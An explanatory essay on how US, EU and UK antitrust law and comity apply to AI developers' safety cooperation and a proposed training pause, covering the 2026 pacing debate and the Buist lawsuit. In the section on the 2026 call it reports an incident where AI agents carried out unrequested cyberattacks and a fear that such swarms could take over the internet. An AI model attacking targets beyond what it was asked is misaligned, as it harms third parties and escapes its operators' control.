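# When competition authorities disagree about AI safety cooperation: comity and conflicting obligations in the US, EU and UK

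## How three competition regimes judge a safety agreement, and what comity means

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, forbids rival companies from agreeing to compete less. The textbook offence is fixing a common price, and agreeing to make less of a product or develop it more slowly is similar. "Frontier" developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, must consider this law whenever they think about cooperating on safety. A *safety agreement* is an agreement between competing AI developers to share safety information, test jointly, or limit or delay development or release. Almost no competition lawyer would worry about some of these agreements, but others look like cartels on paper, even though they are meant to improve safety.

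There is no world competition authority. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom each apply their own law to conduct that affects their own markets, even if the companies are based elsewhere. One agreement may therefore have to satisfy three sets of officials and several sets of courts, which can disagree. These disagreements are sometimes softened by *comity*, the voluntary restraint a state shows out of regard for another state's laws and interests. This is already a practical concern. In September 2026, the month of a public call to slow frontier AI, plaintiffs sued four developers over an alleged agreement to slow it, as Scripps News reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

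### Who can act against an agreement, and with what

In the United States, four kinds of enforcer can challenge the same agreement. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division brings civil cases and is the only one that can also bring criminal cases. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a separate agency, brings civil cases. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their own state's statutes. Private plaintiffs can also sue, and they bring most antitrust cases, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a survey of how American law treats cooperation between AI developers.

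The Sherman Act of 1890 now sets maximum criminal penalties of $100 million for a company, and $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual, according to FindLaw's *Trusts, etc., in restraint of trade illegal; penalty*. Civil liability is probably the larger worry. A private plaintiff who wins collects three times the loss, as the FTC explains, and can get a court order against the practice. Each member of a conspiracy is liable for the whole trebled sum, and under federal antitrust law a member who pays it cannot recover the others' shares from them.

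A company that settles with one enforcer can still face litigation from others. In March 2026 the Justice Department settled its monopoly case against the concert company Live Nation mid-trial. As of mid-April, more than 30 states were still pursuing the case, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

Enforcement is more concentrated in the European Union, where the European Commission investigates, decides cases and imposes fines. Companies can appeal to the EU courts in Luxembourg. A fine can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous business year, which for the largest technology companies means tens of billions of dollars. Member states' competition authorities also apply the same treaty rule. National courts hear claims for damages, which are limited to compensation and not trebled. An agreement that breaks the rule is void. EU law does not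 impose prison sentences for breaking it, but the laws of some member states do.

In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose fines up to the same 10% ceiling. It can also ask a court to bar a director from running companies for up to 15 years. Individuals face up to five years in prison under a separate cartel offence, which covers agreements to limit supply or production as well as price-fixing. The offence does not cover arrangements published in advance as the statute prescribes, so it poses little risk to developers who announce a pause that way. Claimants can sue in the High Court or the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court that can hear a class action on behalf of every customer in the class who does not opt out.

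### The American test, and why safety is a weak defence

Section 1 of the Sherman Act makes illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts have never read this literally, because every contract restrains somebody. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output usually fall under the *per se rule*, which makes them illegal whatever the reasons for them. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must first show harm to competition, and the defendants then put forward some benefit to competition. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a milder restraint would have produced the same benefit.

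Where a pause falls depends a good deal on its design. Felstead works through four versions of a scheme that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett put forward in 2023, in which developers stop work on a model after it fails tests for dangerous capabilities:

- Each developer pauses of its own accord. There is no agreement, and so very little antitrust risk.
- The developers sign a contract to pause whenever one of them finds a dangerous model. They are then agreeing to curtail research and supply, and they risk per se condemnation for restricting output.
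- Each signs separately with a common auditor, whose bad news about one developer's model obliges all of them to stop. The effect is much the same, though an independent auditor and objective tests would give the lawyers at least an argument for the rule of reason.
- A law requires the pause. Obeying it does not violate US antitrust law.

Sharing test results is an easier case, and Felstead expects most joint testing and incident reporting to survive a challenge. Some caution is still warranted. In a series of court filings summarised by Arnold & Porter, the Justice Department has argued that exchanging information can violate section 1 on its own, even if the data are aggregated and there is no agreement on prices. The filings of early 2026 concerned turkey and frozen potato producers who passed commercial data through a benchmarking service. A list of ways to get past a model's safeguards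 is unlike that commercial data, but a projected release date is fairly similar to it.

Even if a court judges a pause under the rule of reason, safety as such does not count in its favour under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to quote a price before the client had chosen an engineer. If a client insisted on comparing prices, the engineer had to try to change the client's mind and, failing that, withdraw. When the government sued, the society argued that bidding wars would push engineers towards cheap and inferior work and so endanger the public. The trial court made no finding on whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that it did not have to. The rule of reason concerns an agreement's effect on competition, and the Court's syllabus describes the defence that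 competition itself is the danger as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

Developers who agree to slow down would say that racing makes them cut corners. The engineers in *Professional Engineers* made the same argument with lower stakes, and the Court held that the importance of their work to public safety did not justify an exception. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, asked a panel of unnamed antitrust specialists about AI slowdown agreements and published their answers in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One of them thinks *Professional Engineers* arguably rules out any weighing of lost competition against safety, and adds that such weighing is beyond the agencies' expertise and would lead them to consider every other social goal of the day.

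How much room the case leaves is open to argument. The Court accepted that ethical norms can be lawful if they promote competition. It also traced the rule of reason back to an English judgment of 1711, which upheld a baker's promise not to compete with the man who had bought the bakery. The promise was part of a legitimate sale, and a limit on competition can be lawful if it is necessary to a larger legitimate venture. Courts apply the rule of reason to sports leagues on similar grounds, because a league cannot exist without rules among its competitors. Another member of the Chamber's panel is satisfied that the rule of reason, as it stands, can handle legitimate safety cooperation. That seems right for joint testing, which gives customers safer products and better information about them. It is harder to see how the rule could accommodate a pause, because the benefit of a pause comes from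 developers competing less for a while.

### Article 101 and the Chapter I prohibition

EU law assesses an agreement in two steps. First, Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition and that may affect trade between member states. Its examples include agreements that limit or control "technical development". Lawyers call an agreement that is harmful by its nature a restriction "by object", and the Commission need not prove that it had an actual effect on the market.

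An agreement can restrict competition without involving prices. In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the cartel. Good intentions do not help at this step. In 2008 the EU Court of Justice held that an agreement can restrict competition by object even if it also pursues legitimate aims. That case concerned Irish beef processors who had agreed to cut capacity in an ailing industry.

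Paragraph 3 is where those aims get their hearing. An agreement that restricts competition is nonetheless lawful if the parties can prove all four of these conditions:

1. It improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the resulting benefit.
3. The restrictions are indispensable to that benefit.
4. The parties gain no possibility of eliminating competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

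In principle, any agreement can qualify for this exception, even one that restricts competition by object. This is the main difference from the American per se rule, and it means the parties can at least argue that their agreement improves safety. They have to make that argument in economic terms, though. Under its 2023 guidelines, the Commission counts a benefit to society at large only to the extent that consumers in the relevant market share in it. The fourth condition may be the hardest to meet in an industry with a handful of leading developers, and an agreement that fails it does not qualify, however large its benefits.

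Since a 2002 case on the rules of the Dutch bar, the Court of Justice has sometimes held that restrictions serving a public interest fall outside Article 101(1) altogether. In December 2023 it ruled that this narrower exception does not cover agreements that restrict competition by object, and an authority would be tempted to classify a joint pause as one of these.

The *Chapter I prohibition* in the Competition Act 1998 is the British counterpart. Its wording is nearly the same, except that it refers to trade within the United Kingdom rather than trade between member states, and section 9 of the Act contains the same four conditions. British courts had to follow EU case law until the end of 2020. They can now depart from it, so the two tests may diverge, though they still share most of their content.

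### How much an official approval is worth

Companies look for some indication from the government of whether a safety agreement is lawful, rather than wait to find out in court. These indications vary widely in legal force.

Silence gives the parties to an agreement the least assurance, because an authority that knows of the agreement and does nothing has promised nothing and may act years later. An authority that publicly says it has an open mind is hardly more helpful, since nobody can plan around that. In September 2026, for example, Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that a top US official had said enforcers needed to hear more about AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

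The next option is a statement that the authority does not currently intend to challenge the agreement. In the US, this is the *business review letter*. Companies describe a proposed agreement to the Justice Department, which may reply that it has no present intention to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Under the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division business review procedure* (2010), a letter covers only the companies that joined in the request and only the Department's intention on the day it signs. The Department "remains completely free" to sue later, although the Division had never brought a criminal case after a favourable letter if the companies had disclosed everything. The request and its supporting documents go into a public file unless the company shows good cause to keep them out, and the Department may keep what it has received even if the company withdraws.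 A developer may therefore have to disclose a lot about an unreleased model to get a non-binding answer.

The procedure was dormant from 2021 until 8 July 2026, when a senior Justice Department official, Dina Kallay, invited companies to use it again. Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice* (2026) counts more than 150 letters issued between 1991 and 2021, usually three to six months after the request. The law firm warns that a short-staffed Division may now take longer, and stresses that a letter binds neither courts nor private litigants. Felstead suggested in 2025 that AI developers stayed away because the Department might decline to answer and leave them more exposed than before, a risk that remains after the restart.

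General guidance would help companies that do not want to ask about a particular deal, but the United States currently has little. The Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. They included "safety zones", such as those for groups with no more than 20% of a market or for joint research facing at least three independent rival efforts. Felstead doubts that these zones would have helped frontier developers, who are too few and too large. On 23 February 2026 the two agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance, with comments due by 24 April. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance* lists topics including algorithmic pricing, data sharing and labour collaborations, but not AI safety. The agencies were still working on the guidance on 1 July,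 when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked its specialists what it should address.

In the EU, companies once notified their agreements to the Commission and waited for a formal exemption. Since May 2004 they have had to judge for themselves whether they meet the four conditions, and they bear the risk of being wrong. For novel questions the Commission offers *informal guidance*, a non-binding letter on how the law applies. It issued the first two letters under its current policy on 9 July 2025. One concerned car makers who wanted to negotiate patent licences as a group, and the other concerned port operators who wanted to buy electric equipment together. Both letters set conditions, such as limits on the information the companies could exchange. The law firm Steptoe sees them as a sign of a more approachable Commission, and notes that they took about seven months. At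 that pace, guidance requested at the start of a six-month pause would arrive after the pause had ended. Steptoe says the Commission will not investigate while the facts stay the same, but the letters create no rights for anyone. The car makers had also gone to the German competition authority, which cleared their plan for Germany a year before the Commission's letter.

The CMA has gone further than the Commission on environmental agreements. In its 2023 *Green Agreements Guidance*, it invites companies to discuss proposed agreements with it informally. It promises not to fine companies that do so if it raises no objection, even if it later decides that the agreement broke the law. The promise does not bind courts or cover AI. AI developers have only the CMA's general 2023 guidance on agreements between competitors and whatever the CMA is willing to tell them in a meeting.

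An exemption or an immunity is stronger, because it changes the law that applies and so stops private plaintiffs as well. A grant of *antitrust immunity* takes a named agreement outside US antitrust law. Congress can also exempt a whole class of conduct, as it did in 2015 for companies that exchange information about cyber threats. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures more limited protection. Courts judge them under the rule of reason instead of the per se rule, and ventures that notify the agencies face single instead of triple damages. Joint testing would probably qualify, but a pause probably would not, because the statute excludes agreements that restrict output. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes that Congress extend the Act to pauses that are tied to a specific risk, limited in time and subject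 to review. Most of the Chamber's panel would prefer guidance and prompt letters to action by Congress, and one member points to the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Europe also has exemptions, mostly for whole categories of agreement. EU farmers, for example, can coordinate on sustainability in ways that other producers cannot, and in July 2025 the Commission let French winemakers agree on indicative prices under this exemption. British ministers can exclude an agreement from the Chapter I prohibition by order for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". They used this power in 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate supplies during the pandemic.

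The highest level is an order, a law or binding decision that requires the companies to act as they do. The levels below it are all *official permission*, meaning an act by which a state allows an agreement without requiring it. The difference between an order and a full immunity hardly matters at home, where both protect the companies, but it matters a great deal abroad because a company with permission to pause is still free not to.

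### Comity between authorities

Comity matters when one state allows or requires what another forbids. In *Hilton v. Guyot* (1895), the US Supreme Court placed it between absolute obligation and mere courtesy, and no one has defined it much more precisely since. Competition authorities distinguish two forms.

*Negative comity* means an authority takes another country's important interests into account before it acts, and may hold back. For example, the Justice Department might shelve a case against a joint testing programme that the British government considers vital to national security.

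Under *positive comity*, one authority asks another to act against conduct in the other's territory that harms the requesting authority's market. For example, the Commission could ask the Justice Department to investigate developers who have agreed in California to keep a model from European customers.

In both cases, the authority showing restraint or receiving the request can decide otherwise, and the companies have no right to insist. Private plaintiffs have no duty of comity. Judges apply their own form of it. In American antitrust cases since *Hartford Fire* (1993), this has depended largely on whether there is a *true conflict*, meaning that a company cannot obey both countries' laws at once.

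### The test agreement

An invented case makes it easier to see where the three regimes part. Four AI developers, none of them European, sell their models in the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom. Their *test agreement* has these terms:

- Each developer tells the others what it learns about dangerous capabilities in its own models, such as the ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks.
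- For six months, none of them starts a training run above a set size anywhere in the world.
- A developer may start such a run sooner if outside evaluators approve it.

A training run is the long computation that produces a new model, and its size is the amount of computing it takes. Under the agreement, runs already under way continue. The agreement has no terms on prices, customers or the release of finished models, and no government has ordered it.

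The exchange of findings goes a step further than the 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's public models. The six-month limit is close to the pausing contract in Felstead's analysis, which is the version with the greatest antitrust risk. The outside check resembles the common auditor.

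## The 2026 call to slow frontier AI and the official responses

In July 2026 more than a thousand people at AI labs asked for a mechanism to pace frontier development, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. No one was hurt, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked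 computers. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
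3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Antitrust law applies to agreements between companies, and Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He thought it would help if the US government mediated the talks between labs "or at least" enabled them. Officials would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but would not have to take part, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

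The waiver Amodei requested for conversations between labs would let them share information about dangerous capabilities, but it would not obviously cover a promise to train more slowly, which carries most of the legal risk. Either he expected the government to deal with limits on pace in some other way, or he interpreted "conversations" broadly. He also wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, so the test agreement, which rules out large new runs for six months, is stricter than the pacing he described.

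Support came the same day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Constantin dates Altman's reply to the day after the essay, but both came out on 12 September. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed publicly.

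Two days later Altman went further, saying OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but would not wait for Congress or an antitrust exemption before it started "providing this confidence". He seems to have meant public confidence that American companies are developing AI responsibly, which he thought worth some cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. A company can run evaluations and hire auditors without anyone's permission, but shared standards require other companies to take part, so it is unclear how much Altman meant to do with rivals before the law changed.

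According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Meta and the French developer Mistral opposed the call. A slowdown that leaves strong developers outside is less likely to eliminate competition, and so more likely to meet the last of the four conditions under Article 101. But if customers can switch to an outsider's faster-improving model, the slowdown also does less for safety, which leaves less benefit to weigh against the restriction of competition. An outsider normally gains when its rivals agree to produce less. Regulation that binds everyone, or a standard that its rivals wrote, is a greater threat to it.

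### What officials said and what it is worth

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said at Georgetown University on 15 September that if companies ask for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off", and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious". He argued that regulation keeps new competitors out, while an exemption lets the incumbents stop competing with each other. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, described his remarks as the first public indication of the Trump administration's view of the proposal.

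Ferguson said he was giving a personal opinion, did not name Anthropic, and noted that the president would set AI policy. His remarks do not bind the FTC, let alone the Justice Department, the states or private plaintiffs. He objected to a lobbying strategy and did not say that a safety agreement would break the law. A company that wanted only to exchange test results would have little reason for alarm, but one hoping for the FTC's help with an exemption would have more.

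On 16 September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen offered to convene the labs. Her offer was a political statement, not a decision under Article 101. Any agreement the labs reached at such a meeting would still have to meet the article's four conditions, and the Commission's own competition officials could investigate it.

A day later, the EU's top antitrust enforcer argued that competition can mitigate AI risk and raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies, as Law360 reported. The top US official who wanted to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them spoke the same day. The two European positions do not strictly contradict each other, since labs can meet to discuss testing and compete on everything else. The positions would be harder to reconcile if the labs agreed at the meeting to a joint limit on training.

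Competition could make AI safer, because a developer that has to win customers from its rivals has a reason to build models that do not misbehave. Amodei partly agrees. Anthropic's founding idea was a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives an example from hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies that lost out. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. A common standard could weaken this rivalry if no company did more than it required, which was roughly the Commission's complaint about the German car makers and their diesel exhausts. But the argument from competition is more convincing for reliability than for catastrophic risk, because competition also rewards speed and a customer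 has little reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

The Commission is badly placed to grant what Amodei wanted from Washington. It no longer grants individual exemptions, and its only soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability, as Constantin pointed out. Nobody had asked it for clearance at the time of the essay. The 2003 regulation that ended the old exemptions does let the Commission declare on its own initiative, in the public interest, that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement. But companies cannot apply for such a declaration, and the Commission did not use this power for at least the regulation's first twenty years.

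Much of Amodei's plan needs no waiver in Europe because it is already law. Since August 2025, as Constantin noted, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to run adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Each developer owes these duties separately, so complying involves no agreement with a rival. But the Act does not require anyone to slow down, which is the part of the plan with the greatest antitrust risk.

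Developers have to infer the British view of a slowdown from the CMA's general guidance or ask for it. Ministers who believed the September warnings could presumably use their power to exclude a pause from the Chapter I prohibition.

President Trump at first rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". On 29 September, however, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the terms were to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

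A president's signature would probably not protect the companies from antitrust liability in American courts. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus petrol to keep its price from falling, and they argued that federal officials had known of the scheme and encouraged it. The Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval conferred no immunity, because Congress had laid down how companies were to obtain it. The accord is safer because a company can tighten its own controls and hire its own auditors without restricting competition.

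The administration's tone hardened in October. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, and the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to shield their profits from competitors. The remark has no legal force. By this account, the companies had moved from seeking a narrow waiver for conversations to seeking a broad exemption for the slowdown itself, which would solve more of the legal problem but is much harder to defend as a modest safety measure.

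### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after the essay and before the agencies had made up their minds, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent a nationwide class of paying subscribers. Buyers outside the United States face separate limits on suing there. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* allege that the competitors agreed to improve their products more slowly, in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

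The plaintiffs allege harm to the value of the subscriptions. Subscribers who pay a monthly fee expect the model to keep getting better. On the plaintiffs' theory, they get less for the same money if the leading developers agree that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce". This is in effect a price increase. The theory has a basis in antitrust law, which recognises harm to quality and innovation as well as price.

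Cartel cases typically depend on evidence from secret meetings, leaked emails or a conspirator who confesses in return for leniency, but according to Stan, the *Buist* complaint contains no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes. The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They allege that Amodei proposed the agreement in his essay, Altman, Musk and Hassabis accepted it in their replies, and Lehane confirmed it.

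Public statements can prove a conspiracy, and *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) is a fairly close precedent. The manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight as addressees on each letter, and asked them to make rival cinemas charge a minimum price and stop showing double bills. The distributors largely went along with it. The Supreme Court held that there could be a conspiracy without proof that they had talked to each other, because each knew that the plan called for joint action and took part. Every competitor could see Amodei's essay and the others' answers to it.

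The distributors, however, changed their contracts, and it is less clear what the AI developers did. "Dario is right" is an opinion, and Musk could hold it while training models as fast as SpaceXAI's computers allow. The one specific promise that Altman matched in September concerned outside evaluators, and hosting them does not limit output. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, not merely possible, to survive a motion to dismiss. Lehane's confirmation of several weeks of joint work is probably their best fact, but its value depends on whether the labs were discussing test methods or training schedules.

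The plaintiffs also emphasize the exchange about a waiver. Amodei wrote that the labs needed one. The plaintiffs answer that no such waiver exists, that Congress has passed no exemption, and that no agency has ordered the conduct. They present the request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. The inference from the request is weak, because careful companies often ask for legal clearance and a court that punished them for it would discourage others from asking. Altman's statement is more awkward for the defendants, because on its own it sounds like a decision to go ahead without permission. With the words about "confidence" restored, it could just as well refer to steps that OpenAI may lawfully take alone.

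Timing is another difficulty for the plaintiffs. Even if the four companies did agree on 12 September, subscribers can hardly have lost much by the 18th. To collect damages, the plaintiffs would have to show how good the models would have been without the agreement, which is hard to estimate because AI companies struggle to predict even their own next release. An injunction is a more realistic goal, since it requires only a threatened loss. The plaintiffs might also have to separate the alleged agreement from lobbying, because American law lets competitors petition the government together, even for rules that would restrict competition. They say they do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

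They also do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They do not need to, because under *Professional Engineers* a sincere belief that competition is dangerous is no defence. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could "kill us all" if "private self-serving agreements" between companies govern its safety. The warning is good rhetoric, but it is in tension with the claim that subscribers are entitled to faster progress.

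The companies did not immediately comment, and no court had tested any of the complaint when Stan described it on 20 September. The usual first test is a motion to dismiss. That motion matters more than the thin damages suggest because, if the case survives, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, including whatever the labs wrote to each other during those weeks of talks.

Even if *Buist* fails, it shows developers that openness carries legal risk in the United States. In Britain, a developer that publishes an arrangement in the prescribed way avoids the criminal cartel offence, whereas the plaintiffs in California based their complaint on the public announcements. The FTC could go further than the plaintiffs because it can challenge an invitation to collude without showing that anyone accepted it. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, an advertising company whose chief executive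 had used a 2004 call with investors to signal the terms on which it would end a price war with its only rival. An essay that asks the government for permission is a much less attractive target than that call.

### Exemption, guidance or neither

The main argument for an exemption is that private plaintiffs can sue even if an agency promises not to, and *Buist* was filed within a week. Because plaintiffs could win triple damages and *Professional Engineers* makes a safety defence difficult, a cautious general counsel would probably veto anything beyond joint testing, however worried the company's researchers were. Supporters add that no developer wants to slow down alone. Amodei responds that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead".

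Like a cartel, a coordinated slowdown would benefit its members, because slower development reduces computing bills and extends the life of each existing model. The leading companies would gain the most. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive called for a slowdown. The company was preparing to go public, had just had two consecutive profitable quarters and reportedly saw a potential market of more than $30 trillion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the call for an exemption as "a ruse". Ferguson's suspicion and the administration's talk of moats are similar objections.

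A company can profit from a slowdown that is also necessary, so suspicion about motives does not settle whether to allow one. Karpf accepts that the present race is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". It is better to ask how an exemption could deny the companies the benefits of a cartel. Felstead's proposal tries to do this by tying a pause to a specific risk, a time limit and outside review. Another approach is government supervision. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to let competing suppliers of medical equipment coordinate under an agreement during the pandemic, with an antitrust defence for what they did under it. Federal officials sponsored the agreement and ran the meetings. In Amodei's version, the government would permit the talks but need not attend, so it lacks the safeguard that would do most to answer his critics.

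Others, including the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, think the argument about a waiver exaggerates the problem. Miller writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have several ways to work together on safety, with different degrees of protection and oversight. Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel also preferred guidance to legislation. Officials can issue guidance without Congress and change it when they learn more, and it does not give a few large companies a lasting privilege. Guidance seems the right choice for joint testing, incident reports and the exchange of findings about dangerous capabilities, because the law is already fairly favorable to such work and the companies mainly lack reassurance.

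Guidance does not help much with a pause, because it cannot make an illegal agreement legal or stop private plaintiffs from suing. An agency might also hesitate to say in writing that competitors may agree to limit output for the public good, because other industries could then seek the same permission by citing public benefits of their own.

Others would offer neither. Some of them trust competition. Karpf instead thinks the AI industry should not "be permitted to police and regulate itself" at all, an objection that would stand even if every executive were sincere. On this view, if AI must slow down, elected governments should require it of everyone. Hanley and Rao would give the labs' safety talks a formal structure "until real leadership arrives in Washington". That leadership may not arrive in time. If Amodei is right about six to twelve months, waiting for Congress is itself risky.

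Unlike an exemption, though, a legal requirement to pause would bind companies such as Meta that do not want to slow down. It would also replace the agreement between competitors, leaving much less for antitrust law to prohibit. But legislators would have to decide how fast AI should develop, a question that even the companies find hard.

### From a waiver to legislation

Congress had some interest in the subject before the essay drew wide attention to it. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that the senators' effort had taken on new significance with the debate over AI safety. Legislators often attach such measures to the defence bill because Congress passes one every year, and a proposal that could not pass alone may pass as part of it.

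In October a draft AI bill leaked from Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, described it as a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that it was clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. This makes an exemption seem less likely, because if a writer who worries a great deal about AI risk finds Anthropic's terms too favourable to the industry, Ferguson is unlikely to be easier to persuade.

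Amodei returned to the subject in November and proposed five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without effective human control. It would provide for pacing frontier development more generally. Amodei still considered a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable. In the meantime, Anthropic would take first steps along these lines voluntarily and on its own.

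In September the plan was for the companies to coordinate under a government waiver. By November Amodei was describing the same step as governments and industry working together to "govern the pace of AI", and was asking for much of it to be put in a statute. This is a better legal position, because a company that obeys a statutory limit on the pace of development is following an order, and a company that slows down by itself has made no agreement with its rivals. Only a voluntary pact among competitors needs an exemption.

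Congress did not act quickly on the new proposals. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported on 1 December that they had met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

None of the official responses from September to December formally approves or condemns a safety agreement. Ferguson gave an opinion, von der Leyen made an offer, the White House accord is not binding, and the "moat-digging" comment was only a remark. So far, the disagreements have also been within governments at least as much as between them. Under comity, an authority or court is expected to respect another state's considered policy, but neither Washington nor Brussels has yet put a policy on AI slowdowns into legal form.

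## Hartford Fire: why permission abroad is no defence in a US court

If British ministers excluded a safety agreement from the Chapter I prohibition and American subscribers then sued its developers in California, the ministers' order would probably not protect the developers. Since Hartford Fire in 1993, American courts have mainly asked whether there is a true conflict between the two countries' laws. There is none when British law permits a company to slow down but does not require it, because the company can obey both. The developers might have done better in the 1980s, when some courts gave weight to a foreign government's permission.

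### Balancing interests before 1993

The Sherman Act covers trade "with foreign nations" as well as trade between American states, but Congress did not specify how far abroad it applies. In 1909 the Supreme Court doubted that the Act reached conduct outside the United States, but later courts abandoned that doubt. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, an appeals court held that foreigners acting abroad break the Act if they set out to restrain imports into the United States and succeed. Lawyers call this the *effects test*.

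The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found the effects test incomplete in *Timberlane Lumber Co. v. Bank of America* (1976). Timberlane, an Oregon company, wanted to mill timber in Honduras and ship it to the United States. It accused the bank of passing an old debt on the mill to a front man, who used the Honduran courts to cripple the business. Honduras plainly had a stake in this dispute, and a test that considered only American trade gave a judge no way to take it into account. The Ninth Circuit therefore added a further question: are American interests strong enough, compared with those of other countries, to justify applying American law? It gave trial judges seven things to weigh:

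- how far American law conflicts with foreign law or policy
- the parties' nationality and places of business
- how likely each country is to secure compliance
- how large the effects on the United States are, compared with those elsewhere
- whether the defendants set out to harm American commerce
- whether they could have foreseen the harm
- how much of the conduct took place in the United States, compared with abroad

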